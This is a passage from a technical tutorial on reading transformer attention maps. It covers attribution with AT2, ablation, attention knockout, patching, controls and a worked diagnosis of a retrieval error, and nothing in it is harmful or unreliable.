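To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and removed random sets of sources from each one 32 times, dropping half of the sources on average. They measured how the probability of the generated text changed and chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted these changes. This requires about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once per model. Scoring a new answer afterwards took less than half the time of a single run.

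Removing sources in random combinations also helps with duplicates. If two documents contain the same fact, each matters when the other is missing, so the training data can reveal influence that removing one document at a time would miss. But the scores are additive, so they can't capture that the second copy adds little when the first is present.

The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. They measured how far the answer's probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient method. It did about as well as methods that need at least 32 new runs for every answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention was quite inaccurate. Coefficients learned from general instruction data worked nearly as well as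 those learned from the task itself.

In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find a player's shortest field goal in an American football report. A head in layer 19 attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances listed in the model's answer. Two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words, and the plain average was highest for a token with no obvious connection to the answer.

Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores also improved the model's answers to questions that required combining two passages from a longer list, by removing distracting text.

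This is strong evidence that attention maps contain usable information about influence, and that averaging discards much of it. But a high coefficient doesn't show that a head moved the information, because the head may only attend to the same passages as the heads that did. A developer can use AT2 to find which document probably mattered, but not to determine how the model used it.

### Predicting an error and explaining it

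Attention can also help predict which answers are wrong. Lookback Lens, a method published by Chuang and colleagues in 2024, looks for statements that the documents in the prompt don't support. For each head, it computes a lookback ratio:

$$\frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

$A_{\text{context}}$ is the average weight on context tokens, and $A_{\text{new}}$ is the average on tokens the model has already generated. A classifier trained on labelled answers combines the ratios from all heads. Like AT2, the classifier depends on differences between heads, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite the work as evidence that some heads are more useful than others for detecting hallucinations.

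A detector like this can work well even if the ratio doesn't measure how much the model relied on the documents. Suppose a head gives 0.30 of its weight to 300 document tokens, 0.10 to 20 generated tokens and 0.60 to BOS. The average weight per token is 0.001 for the documents and 0.005 for the generated text, so the ratio is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.005), or 0.17. If the software counts BOS as part of the context, the ratio rises to 0.37, although the head's attention to the documents hasn't changed. The classifier can adjust to either definition during training, but a developer who reads the ratio as a measure of reliance could draw different conclusions from the same attention weights.

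The larger problem is that a low ratio could accompany an error without causing it. Suppose a model is asked for a contract's date, but the retrieved documents don't contain it. The heads may attend less to the context because nothing there is relevant, and the model makes up a date. The missing information causes both the low ratio and the wrong answer, so making the heads attend more to the context wouldn't help. In another prompt, the date is there, but the heads that should copy it attend elsewhere. A detector could flag both answers with equal confidence, but redirecting the model's attention could correct only the second.

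## Testing a reading by intervention

To find out whether a model gave the wrong date because its heads attended too little to the documents, a developer has to change the attention and see whether the date changes. Interventions range from editing the text to replacing a single vector, and each tests a different claim.

| Intervention | Claim it tests | What remains possible if nothing changes |
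|---|---|---|
| Change the input text | The passage affects the output by some route | Another passage, or training, supplies the same information |
| Ablate a head | The output depends on this head | Other heads carry the same information or compensate (self-repair) |
| Block chosen links (attention knockout) | The output depends on what these queries read directly from these keys | The information arrives through other positions, heads or layers |
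| Patch only the attention pattern | Two runs differ because the head attends to different places | The head attends to the same places in both runs and needs to |
| Patch only the values | Two runs differ because of what the head reads at those places | The content is the same in both runs and the model needs it |

### Changing the text

Suppose a model answers that customers have 30 days to request a refund, and the attention map has a bright patch over document 2. The developer can change "30" to "45" in that document. If the answer changes to 45 days, the model used the document. Replacing the number is better than deleting the document, because deletion also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it. A changed answer still doesn't show that the number reached the answer through the attention in the bright patch.

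The choice of replacement determines what the test can find. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares "An animal that is not an amphibian is" with "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is". Because "indeed" takes the place of "not", the prompts differ in little except the negation. Another common comparison is between a prompt about which country Barcelona is in and one about which country Beijing is in. This can reveal which components carry the city's identity, but not which ones detect that the answer should be a country, because that is true of both prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore recommends testing a range of replacement prompts.

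### Ablating a head

A developer who ablates a head has to replace its output with something. Zero is the simplest choice, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that it is arbitrary and can push the model far outside its usual range of internal states. The alternatives are the head's average output over many prompts (mean ablation) and its output on another prompt (resample ablation). Both remove only information that varies between prompts. If a head adds the same vector to every English sentence, mean ablation over English sentences leaves that vector in place, while zero ablation removes it.

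Mean and resample ablation can also disagree. Suppose a head outputs 2 on half of all prompts and −2 on the rest, and a later block turns negative numbers into 0. On a prompt where the head outputs 2, the block also outputs 2. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with 0, a value the head never produces, so the block's output falls by 2. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with 2 half the time and −2 otherwise, so the block's output falls by 1 on average. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that, in general, mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many insertions.

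With activation patching, the developer also chooses a direction. Copying a corrupted value into the clean run (noising) tests whether the component is necessary, and copying a clean value into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, denoising one restores the answer, but noising one does nothing, so a developer who only uses noising could wrongly call a duplicated head irrelevant. If the answer needs both heads, noising either one breaks it, but denoising one does nothing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that, without further assumptions, neither effect limits the other.

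A component that restores the answer may not be where the model computed it. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a component can look important because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier components.

### Knocking out links

Attention knockout blocks individual cells of the attention map. The usual method sets a cell's score to minus infinity before the softmax, which redistributes the blocked weight among the other positions. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged. For example, if a row has weights of 0.6 on a sink, 0.3 on the target and 0.1 on another token, blocking the target before the softmax raises the other two weights to about 0.86 and 0.14, while zeroing it afterwards leaves them at 0.6 and 0.1.

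| | Sink | Target | Other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Target blocked before the softmax | 0.857 | 0 | 0.143 |
| Target set to zero after the softmax | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Sink blocked before the softmax | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

If a row of the attention map puts a weight of 0.3 on the target token and 0.7 on one other token, blocking the target before the softmax raises the other weight to 1, a 43% increase. If the answer changes, the cause could be the loss of the target or the extra weight on the other token. Zeroing the target's weight after the softmax leaves the other weight unchanged, but the row then sums to 0.7, which an ordinary softmax never produces.

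The difference is easy to write down. Let $a$ be the weight on the blocked token, $v_b$ its value vector and $\bar{v}$ the weighted average of the other value vectors. The head's output before the intervention is $a v_b + (1-a)\bar{v}$, and the two methods change it by

$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} = -a\,v_b, \qquad \Delta_{\text{block}} = a\,(\bar{v} - v_b)$$

Blocking a token with attention weight $a$ and value $v$ before the softmax replaces its contribution $av$ with $a\bar{v}$, where $\bar{v}$ is the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' values. If $v$ is close to $\bar{v}$, blocking the token does almost nothing, even when $a$ is 0.9. If $v$ is zero, as it nearly is for many sinks, zeroing does nothing, but blocking still adds $a\bar{v}$. In the table, blocking the sink multiplies the contributions of the other two tokens by 2.5. Damage from blocking a sink therefore doesn't show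 that the sink held information.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* reports interventions on a model that puts 99.3% of its attention on a sink when the attention block should add nothing. Zeroing the sink's value, or swapping it with another input's, had little effect. Redirecting the attention to other tokens changed the output by 0.50 at positions that relied on the sink, compared with 0.08 at positions that hardly used it. The sink was useful because it kept attention away from the other tokens. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* likewise warns that penalising attention to BOS can damage a mechanism that depends on it.

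In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared three interventions on the BOS token of π0.5, a model that controls a robot. They measured how far each intervention moved the model's planned actions from the original plan in each of 15 starting situations.

| Intervention on BOS | Median change in the planned actions |
|---|---|
| Set its value vector to zero | 0.238 |
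| Block it before the softmax | 0.036 |
| Replace its value vector with one from another observation | 0.003 |

Together, the replacement and zeroing results suggest that the model relies on BOS to contribute a vector that is nearly the same in every situation. Either test alone could mislead a developer, who might conclude from the replacement that BOS doesn't matter or from zeroing that it holds important information about the scene.

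Zheng and colleagues also checked whether blocking did less damage than zeroing because the other tokens compensated for the missing contribution. The other tokens didn't, at least not within the attention block. On average, blocking changed the block's output by 5.67 and zeroing changed it by 2.96, yet blocking affected the final actions less. The size of the immediate change was therefore a poor guide to the final effect, and the researchers don't explain why. The averages exclude positions with nearly all their weight on BOS, which include about half the positions in layer 1.

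A less drastic test weakens a link instead of removing it. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) adds $\log \eta$ to the sink's score, which multiplies its weight by $\eta$ before the row is rescaled. With $\eta = 0.5$, the row in the table becomes 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. Repeating the test with several values of $\eta$ shows whether the output changes gradually or only when the sink is almost gone.

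Information can also get around a blocked link. If the answer position can't attend to "Uganda", it may still attend to a full stop that received the information in an earlier layer. To find where a link matters in Llama-3.1-8B, *Progressive Cramming* (2026) uses knockout to block it in one layer at a time, in every layer from the first up to a chosen one, and in every layer from a chosen one to the last. Testing whether the answer depends on a passage at all requires blocking the passage in every layer and for every later position. A null result then rules out any route through attention, though the model may have the same information from elsewhere.

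### Redirecting attention to the sink

Zhou and colleagues used a broad form of knockout to find where models process negation. They let the last token of the prompt attend only to the first token and itself, so the affected heads could no longer bring in information from the rest of the prompt. They expected this change to be fairly mild because the last token already gave these two positions 64–80% of its attention on average in the six models they tested. But it may not be mild for every head, since a head that normally gives them 5% of its weight has that weight multiplied by 20.

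They compared this method with path patching, which replaces a component's output and limits the routes by which the change can spread. Their version ran the negative prompt with the attention outputs of a few layers copied from a run on the positive prompt. They kept the attention patterns in the other layers fixed but let the feed-forward blocks recompute their outputs.

Both methods pointed to middle layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B. In Llama, redirecting attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while redirecting it around layer 17 improved accuracy. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods replace the original output with different things. But both act on attention at the last position, so they could both miss anything the model does elsewhere.

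Redirecting attention has a clear advantage over patching here because it uses only the negative prompt. A patch from the positive prompt removes the original output and also brings in information about the positive prompt, so if the answer changes, either could be responsible.

Zhou and colleagues also redirected attention in every layer from a chosen one onwards. With the best starting layer, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. They picked the best layer using the same prompts, so these gains are probably somewhat inflated. Even so, the gains in all six models are good evidence that some later heads make the correct answer less likely, so a head that affects the output doesn't necessarily help.

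### Patching the pattern or the values

To test whether a head's output differs between two runs because of where it attends or because of the content at those positions, a developer can copy only the attention weights or only the value vectors from one run into the other. Copying the head's whole output doesn't separate these causes. In the invented example below, only one token contributes to the output.

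| Run | Weight on the token | Value | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing run | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Failing run with the pattern from the successful run | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Failing run with the value from the successful run | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Successful run | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

Changing the pattern alone produces a gain of 0.6 and changing the value alone produces 0.3, but the full difference is 1.5. The remaining 0.6 appears only when both change, so the combined patch is worth running too.

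Pattern patching is the most direct test of a claim based on an attention map, because it changes exactly what the map shows. The copied rows come from a real run and already sum to 1, so patching avoids the rescaling problem of knockout. The prompts must have the same number of tokens, in matching positions. As with Busigin and Pinter's split words, a null result may only mean that the two patterns were already alike, so the developer has to block a link to find out whether the head depends on it.

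When patching value vectors, comparing the effect with that at other tokens can matter more than measuring its size. In π0.5, the first and last of 50 planned actions attract extra attention. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the value vectors at these two positions with those from another observation, keeping their original lengths, the robot's success rate fell by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points. The same replacement at two interior positions lowered it by 28.4 points. Without that comparison, the smaller fall might have seemed to show that the tokens receiving extra attention were especially important.

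Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. The robot carries out only the first five actions before planning again, so it performs both interior actions but never the last one. The interior values may matter more simply because the robot uses those actions.

Patching a head's output normally affects every component that takes it as input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines a still finer intervention, edge patching, which replaces the output for only one of those components. This can show, for example, whether a head in layer 14 depends on one in layer 10.

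### When gradients miss a large effect

Testing every component separately can take far too long. On a 1,024-token prompt, the model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch. Attribution patching estimates all the effects for a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation by the corresponding gradient:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (x_{\text{corrupted}} - x_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

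Here $x$ is the activation and $L$ is the output measure. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that this gradient-based estimate can miss important queries and keys when the softmax is saturated, meaning that one weight is close to 1. A small change in the scores then barely moves the weight, so the gradient is tiny, but a large change can still move the attention elsewhere.

Suppose a row has two tokens and the target's score is 8 higher than the other's. The target's weight is 0.9997, and its sensitivity to its own score is

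$$a(1-a) \approx 0.00034$$

If a patch lowers the target's score by 10, the gradient predicts that its weight will fall by 0.0034. The weight actually falls by 0.88, to 0.12, which is about 260 times the estimate. A gradient is therefore most likely to be misleading for the brightest cells on a map.

Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the softmax with the patched query or key. They then apply the gradient to the change in the attention weights:

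$$\text{corrected effect} = (A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}$$

In the example, the correction uses the true fall of 0.88, but it still approximates everything after the attention weights. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two additional forward passes. On the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, the correction removed many of the serious misses in Pythia-12B.

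Estimates can also fail when two effects nearly cancel. If a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its true effect is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11% can bring the estimate close to zero. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the backward pass, removing the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

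"AtP*" (Kramár et al., 2024) recommends using estimates of each component's patching effect to choose candidates, then patching those candidates properly. This catches components that the estimates overrate, but not components they miss. The paper's check for missed components is to patch random subsets of the low-ranked ones. If a low-ranked component has a large effect, subsets that contain it will tend to change the output more than subsets that don't. The check gives a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. The tests covered only Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a few sets of prompts, so the random-subset check is worth repeating on a newer model.

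### Knocking out whole sentences

Researchers can also use attention knockout to estimate which sentences in a long chain of reasoning matter. *OBC-Prune* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide which parts of a model's reasoning should count most when removing some of the model's weights so that it takes fewer resources to run. For each sentence, the method prevents all later tokens from attending to it and measures the average KL divergence between the original and new predictions at those tokens.

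An early sentence can affect more of the later text than one near the end can. Nguyen and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of all earlier sentences:

$$\text{effect}_k = r_k - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} r_j$$

Here $r_k$ is the uncorrected score of sentence $k$. If three sentences have scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the corrected scores are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3.

The correction doesn't remove every effect of position. The first sentence has nothing before it, so it keeps its original score. If all three sentences score 0.3, the corrected scores are 0.3, 0 and 0, and only the first sentence appears important. Averaging over later tokens can also favour late sentences. If a sentence changes only the next ten tokens, with a divergence of 1 at each, it scores 0.1 when 100 tokens follow and 0.5 when 20 do. The pruned models generally performed better than those from other methods, but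 this doesn't show that the scores rank individual sentences correctly.

For debugging, it is safer to compare a sentence with others of similar length at about the same place in other texts. Plotting the intervention's effect at each later token also shows whether the effect was brief or lasting, which you can't see from a single average.

### Controls

Blocking any link with a large weight disturbs the row, so the effect of blocking a chosen link means little without comparing it to the effect of blocking control links. The controls should have about the same weight and distance as the chosen link and, if possible, come from the same head. If the chosen link has a weight of 0.9, no other link in its row can match it, so the controls have to come from other rows or prompts. When the test blocks a whole passage, the control passages should have the same number of tokens.

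Suppose blocking the link from the answer position to "Uganda" lowers the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by 0.8. If 3 of 199 matched control links lower it by at least as much, the chosen link is in the top 2% (4 of 200). This is good evidence if the developer chose the link beforehand, but testing one link in each of LLaMA-3.2-1B's 512 heads would produce about ten results this strong by chance.

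Testing an intervention on one prompt isn't enough. Kramár and colleagues found that some components had a real effect on only one prompt, for instance because they responded to a particular name. Averaging over prompts can hide such a component, and positive and negative effects can cancel in the average. Plotting the result for each prompt shows both problems.

The developer should choose the output measure before the test, because different measures can rank the same interventions differently. Suppose the model chooses between two answers. Lowering the right answer's logit lead from 6 to 4 reduces its probability from 0.998 to 0.982, while lowering the lead from 1 to −1 reduces it from 0.73 to 0.27. The logit difference falls by 2 in both cases, but the probability falls nearly 30 times as much in the second. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends including at least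 one continuous measure that is roughly linear in the logits, such as the logit difference. However, the logit difference depends on which wrong answer the developer picks.

In the robot study, two reasonable measures of an intervention's effect could rank interventions differently. With two of the three replacement observations, changing the endpoint values moved the executed actions more than changing the interior values did, yet it reduced the success rate far less. Repeating the same run without any intervention changed the outcome of 7–11% of episodes, because the hardware didn't always add numbers in the same order. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared each intervention only with a baseline from the same run.

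Even with these controls, the altered state is still unnatural. A real value vector from another prompt, for example, can end up next to hidden states that would never accompany it. Measuring the effect on an unrelated task helps detect general damage. *Progressive Cramming* tests each knockout on both the text the model is meant to reproduce and a separate benchmark. If performance falls equally on both, the blocked link may have no special role in the behaviour under study.

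The result also depends on the source of the replacement. In the robot study, changing only the source observation for the endpoint values altered the outcome of 8–11% of episodes. Using several sources and reporting the range of results shows how much the effect depends on the replacement.

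## A worked diagnosis from map to tested claim

Most diagnoses start from a summary of many attention maps, and a poor summary can direct the reader to the wrong passage even before attention sinks, token position or value vectors complicate the interpretation.

### Averages and maxima

In this invented example, 32 heads process a prompt with three passages, and the answer is in passage 2.

| Heads | BOS | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
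|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 heads with most weight on the sink, each | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 heads that attend to the answer, each | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 1 head that attends to punctuation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Mean of all heads | 0.823 | 0.077 | 0.058 | 0.042 |
| Maximum of all heads | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The mean across heads ranks passage 1 first among the passages, because 29 nearly idle heads each add a little to it. The maximum ranks passage 3 first, because one head attends to punctuation whatever the question is. The maximum becomes less reliable as the number of heads grows. If each of 1,024 heads independently had a 1 in 200 chance of putting a large stray weight on a passage, at least one would do so 99% of the time.

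Heads in real models can differ this much. In *AGPF* (2026), an image model that combines features at several resolutions, one head gives 71% of its attention to one resolution and another gives 57% to a different one.

*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) compares the average entropy of the individual heads' maps with the entropy of their averaged map, which also works as a quick check. If two heads each put all their weight on a different passage, the first number is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit. A large gap means the average blends heads with different targets. In a language model, the sink column should be left out first, because a shared sink lowers both numbers.

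Sinks also complicate attempts to improve the average. *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (2025) gives more influence to low-entropy heads, which raised accuracy by 2.3 to 4.7 percentage points on five classification tasks. In a model with strong sinks, however, the lowest-entropy heads may be the idle ones.

Averaging everything can still be a reasonable choice. *Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does so because individual maps are often diffuse and cover different parts of the image. According to the paper, a well-chosen subset of heads might do slightly better, but the full average was chosen because it needs no tuning for each model.

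Picking one layer is risky too. McDanel, Li and Khaitan (2026) found in *CLAA* that token rankings from a single layer could get much worse at particular layers, and that the first five layers were consistently unreliable. They compared these rankings with attention from the finished answer, so the result measures agreement between attention summaries, not causal influence.

*VisHead-Spec* (2026) tested the effect directly in a small model that drafts text for a larger one to check. One of the draft model's five layers had the largest share of the attention on the image, at 27%. When only that layer could attend to the image, the model kept just 10.6% of the benefit of seeing it.

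### A stated choice: Speculative Prefill

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Speculative Prefill*, explain how they combine attention weights and why. In their method, a small model processes the whole prompt, and its attention determines which tokens go to a much larger model. The score of prompt token $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\,\max_{l,h} A^{(l,h)}_{ji}$$

Here $A^{(l,h)}_{ji}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to token $i$ when the query is the $j$-th of the $N$ tokens the small model generates. Taking the maximum over heads and layers makes important tokens stand out, and averaging over generated tokens weights them equally. Using several generated tokens instead of only the last prompt token is meant to reduce the effects of attention sinks and of a bias toward nearby text. Liu and colleagues also average the scores of neighbouring tokens to reduce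 noise.

This suits their purpose, because keeping a useless token adds only a little computing time, while dropping a necessary one can ruin the answer. With a tenth of a 32,000-token prompt, Llama-3.1-70B scored 99.7 on retrieval tests, compared with 99.6 for the full prompt. On tasks such as finding the most common words, where every word matters, its score fell from 96.9 to 70.0. A false alarm does more harm in debugging, since one stray head could lead the developer to investigate the wrong passage.

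*Cross-Family Speculative Prefill* (2026) uses the same rule, but *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (Galim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) changes it. Its method skips the early layers, where attention is less focused, and includes more query positions from the end of the prompt, because the best number of positions depended on the task. It also replaces the mean over query positions with a maximum that favours later positions.

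Even a published rule can be easy to misread. Liu and colleagues define their scores after the softmax, but McDanel and colleagues describe the same scores as pre-softmax. This difference matters because adding a constant to every score in one head's row leaves its attention weights unchanged, but could give that head the highest score if the maximum is taken before the softmax. A caption should therefore state which heads, layers and query positions the map covers, and how and at what stage it combines them. For heads and layers alone, *Diffusion Instruction Tuning* (2025) lists four combinations of mean and maximum.

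### Colour scales

Plotting software often scales the colours separately for each plot, so the brightest cell looks the same whether its weight is 0.02 or 0.60. Two maps side by side can then look equally strong even though one head puts almost no attention weight on the text.

*SeeDiff* (2025) does something similar with the numbers themselves. To outline objects in images, it divides each map by its own maximum before averaging. Doing the same when comparing passages can reverse their ranking. Suppose one head gives passages 1 and 2 weights of 0.02 and 0.002, and another gives them 0.30 and 0.60. Passage 2 leads in the plain average, by 0.30 to 0.16. If each head's weights are first divided by their maximum, passage 1 leads by 0.75 to 0.55.

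It is safer to use one fixed scale for all plots and print the largest weight next to each. A logarithmic scale keeps small weights visible.

### Finding a head that fits

A head that favours one of three passages at random has a one in three chance of favouring passage 1. On a single prompt, about 341 of 1,024 such heads would appear to support a claim about passage 1. About four would favour the right passage on five prompts in a row, but the expected number for ten in a row is only 0.02. The passages should be in random order, as in *MuDAF* (2025), which scores each head over many questions. Otherwise, a head that always favours the first passage can appear to find the answer.

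Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, prove how much data is enough to choose heads reliably. Suppose there are $H$ heads with scores between 0 and 1, and the average scores of the chosen and unchosen heads differ by at least $\Delta$. With $N$ independent examples, the probability of choosing the right heads is at least

$$1 - 2H e^{-N\Delta^2/2}$$

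For 1,024 heads and the 1,000 examples that Tran and colleagues used, this guarantees a 95% chance of success only if the gap is about 0.15 or more. With one example, it guarantees nothing. (This is a worst-case bound, so fewer examples may be enough in practice.)

Choosing the right heads helps. Tran and colleagues used four models to rank search results by the attention each document received. On a standard set of search tests, the models' average scores ranged from 47.9 to 50.2 with all heads and from 50.9 to 52.4 with eight chosen heads. Their rule favours heads that attend more to the right document than to similar wrong ones. In Qwen3-4B, heads selected by an older rule, based only on the attention weight on the right document, did slightly worse than all the heads together.

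Different selection rules can also pick out different heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares a rule that selects heads that copy text into the answer with one that selects heads that attend from the question to the evidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, only eight heads appeared in the top 32 of both lists. Disabling the heads from the second list almost completely destroyed the model's ability to find a planted fact, while disabling those from the first did much less damage.

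### A constructed case

This example and its numbers are invented. A model with 1,024 heads receives three retrieved passages, the question "When does the museum reopen?", and an instruction to reply with only the date. Passage 1 is an old press release that gives 4 May. Passage 2 is a recent update that gives 9 June, the correct date. Passage 3 is an old newsletter that also gives 4 May.

The model answers "4 May". In the last row of the averaged map, BOS has a weight of 0.70, the press release 0.12, the update 0.06, the newsletter 0.06 and everything else combined 0.06. The developer suspects the press release.

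The developer first prints the tokens. There is one BOS token and no padding, each passage has 60 tokens, and each day of the month is a single token. This check doesn't change the reading of the map, though misplaced labels would have invalidated it. If the press release had been twice as long as the others, its higher attention total would have been weaker evidence, because summing over more tokens tends to give a higher total.

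Next, the developer turns the suspected cause into predictions. If the press release supplied the date, changing its date should change the answer, and blocking attention to it should reduce the model's preference for "4" over "9", measured as the logit of "4" minus the logit of "9" (2.4 in the original run). The developer also writes down a rival explanation, that the newsletter supplied the date and the press release is bright on the map because it comes first. Writing down both explanations before looking at individual heads makes it harder to change them later to fit the results.

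The developer then looks at the heads separately. About 700 of them have a sink share above 0.8. To avoid picking heads that fit by chance, the developer uses ten other prompts, each with a known source and passages in random order, and keeps the four heads that favoured the source in all ten.

On the failing prompt, these heads give an average of 0.20 of their attention to BOS, 0.30 to the press release, 0.12 to the update, 0.28 to the newsletter and 0.10 to everything else. This weakens the reading, because the press release no longer has a clear lead over the newsletter. We would have kept the reading if it did. If the heads had given more than 0.9 to BOS, the attention sink, there would have been little left to interpret.

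It also matters which tokens in the press release receive the weight. *AttnComp* found that attention to the first token of the retrieved text rises when the text is less relevant. If most of the weight were on that token, the reading would be even weaker. Here, most of the weight is on "4".

### Separating the two explanations

From here, the case could end in two ways. Each cell below gives the result for the press release, then the newsletter.

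| Test | Press release caused the error | Its brightness was positional |
|---|---|---|
| Weight above the position baseline | 0.22, 0.12 | 0.08, 0.22 |
| Weight after swapping the two passages | 0.36, 0.22 | 0.12, 0.46 |
| Length of the contribution, weighted by values | 0.51, 0.30 | 0.12, 0.49 |
| Answers that follow the edited date, out of 20 | 18, 1 | 2, 17 |
| Fall in the logit difference when blocked | 3.1, 0.4 | 0.3, 2.9 |

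For the baseline, the developer reruns the model with a neutral question of the same length and subtracts the resulting weights from the original ones. Tran and colleagues use "N/A" as the neutral query, and *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses an uninformative question. The reading is still supported if the press release's weight is well above its baseline, but the support is weaker if subtraction removes most of that weight. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) instead subtracts the average map over a dataset and sets negative results to zero, which would hide a passage that received less attention than usual.

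The developer then swaps the press release and the newsletter. If the press release is still brightest when it comes last, the developer's reading of the map is stronger. If whichever passage comes first is brightest, position explains the brightness, but the press release could still have supplied the date.

If the press release contributes little after the attention weights are multiplied by the value vectors, this interpretation is weaker but still possible, because other heads might carry the date.

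The developer tests the claim by changing the date in the press release to 7 May and the date in the newsletter to 8 May, leaving the update alone. The developer repeats this with 20 versions of the prompt that use different pairs of days. Editing only the press release wouldn't be enough, because the newsletter would still contain the old date.

The reading holds if most answers follow the press release and fails if they follow the newsletter. If most change to 9 June, the error depended on the two old passages agreeing, so neither was the sole cause.

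Finally, the developer blocks attention from all later positions to one passage, in every layer. The controls are 99 passages from other prompts, matched for length, position and attention weight. Blocking any one of them lowers the logit difference by at most 0.6. If blocking the press release lowers it much more than that, the developer keeps the interpretation, but a drop within the range of the controls weakens it. If blocking either old passage alone has little effect but blocking both has a large one, either passage is enough to produce the error.

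### Two endings

In the first ending, the press release caused the error. The answer follows the release's date in 18 of 20 versions, and blocking attention to it lowers the logit difference from 2.4 to −0.7, so "9" now scores higher than "4". The developer can report that the model took the date from the press release in these prompts and needed attention to that passage to do so. The developer could try filtering out old documents or labelling each passage with its publication date.

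In the second ending, the press release is bright on the map because of its position. Its attention falls from 0.30 to 0.12 when it moves to last place, and the answer follows the newsletter in 17 of 20 versions. A developer who trusted the averaged map might have deleted the press release and still got "4 May". The developer should report that the original reading failed and that the newsletter supplied the date.

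These tests don't explain why the model preferred the newsletter to the update. It may favour whichever passage comes last, which the developer can check by swapping the two.

### When only an API is available

A developer using an API that returns only text can't inspect attention maps, sink shares or value vectors, or block links. They can print the tokens if the provider publishes the tokeniser, although the provider's template may add hidden ones. They can still write down a prediction, reorder the passages, edit the dates and remove passages. Three passages give only eight combinations to keep or remove, so testing them all is practical.

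If the API returns log-probabilities, the developer can still measure the logit difference. At a temperature of 1, the log-probability of "4" minus that of "9" equals the difference between their logits, because the softmax total cancels. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) measures how much the output probabilities change when a sentence is removed. Many APIs return only the most likely tokens, so the developer may have to approximate the difference. Without any probabilities, the developer can run each version several times and count how often each answer appears.

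Attention maps from an open model are a poor substitute for maps from the model that made the error. Galim and colleagues used small models to choose which prompt tokens to keep for Llama-3.1-70B. The large model scored 48.4 on long-text tasks when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model chose the tokens, but 46.5 when a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did. They attribute the drop to differences in attention between model families. An open model's map can suggest which passage to edit first, but the edit has to be tested on the model that made the error.

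### Checklist

| Symptom | Likely confound | Cheapest check | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first column is bright in most rows | Attention sink | See whether it stays bright with other text | Sink share of each head |
| The first or last passage is brightest | Position | Swap two passages of equal length | Weights and answers in both orders |
| A rare word is brightest | Number of tokens | Compare the sum with the mean | Token count and method of combining |
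| The average is diffuse | A few active heads among many idle ones | Compare the entropy of single heads and of their average, without sinks | Heads, layers and method of combining |
| Two maps look equally strong | Separate colour scales | Print the largest weight in each | The shared scale |
| One head fits the explanation | Chance | Try the same head on new prompts | Number of heads searched |
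| A bright cell has little effect | Short value vector | Measure the length of its contribution | Contribution next to weight |
| Removing a passage changes nothing | Another copy of the fact | Give each copy a different value | Results of single and joint edits |
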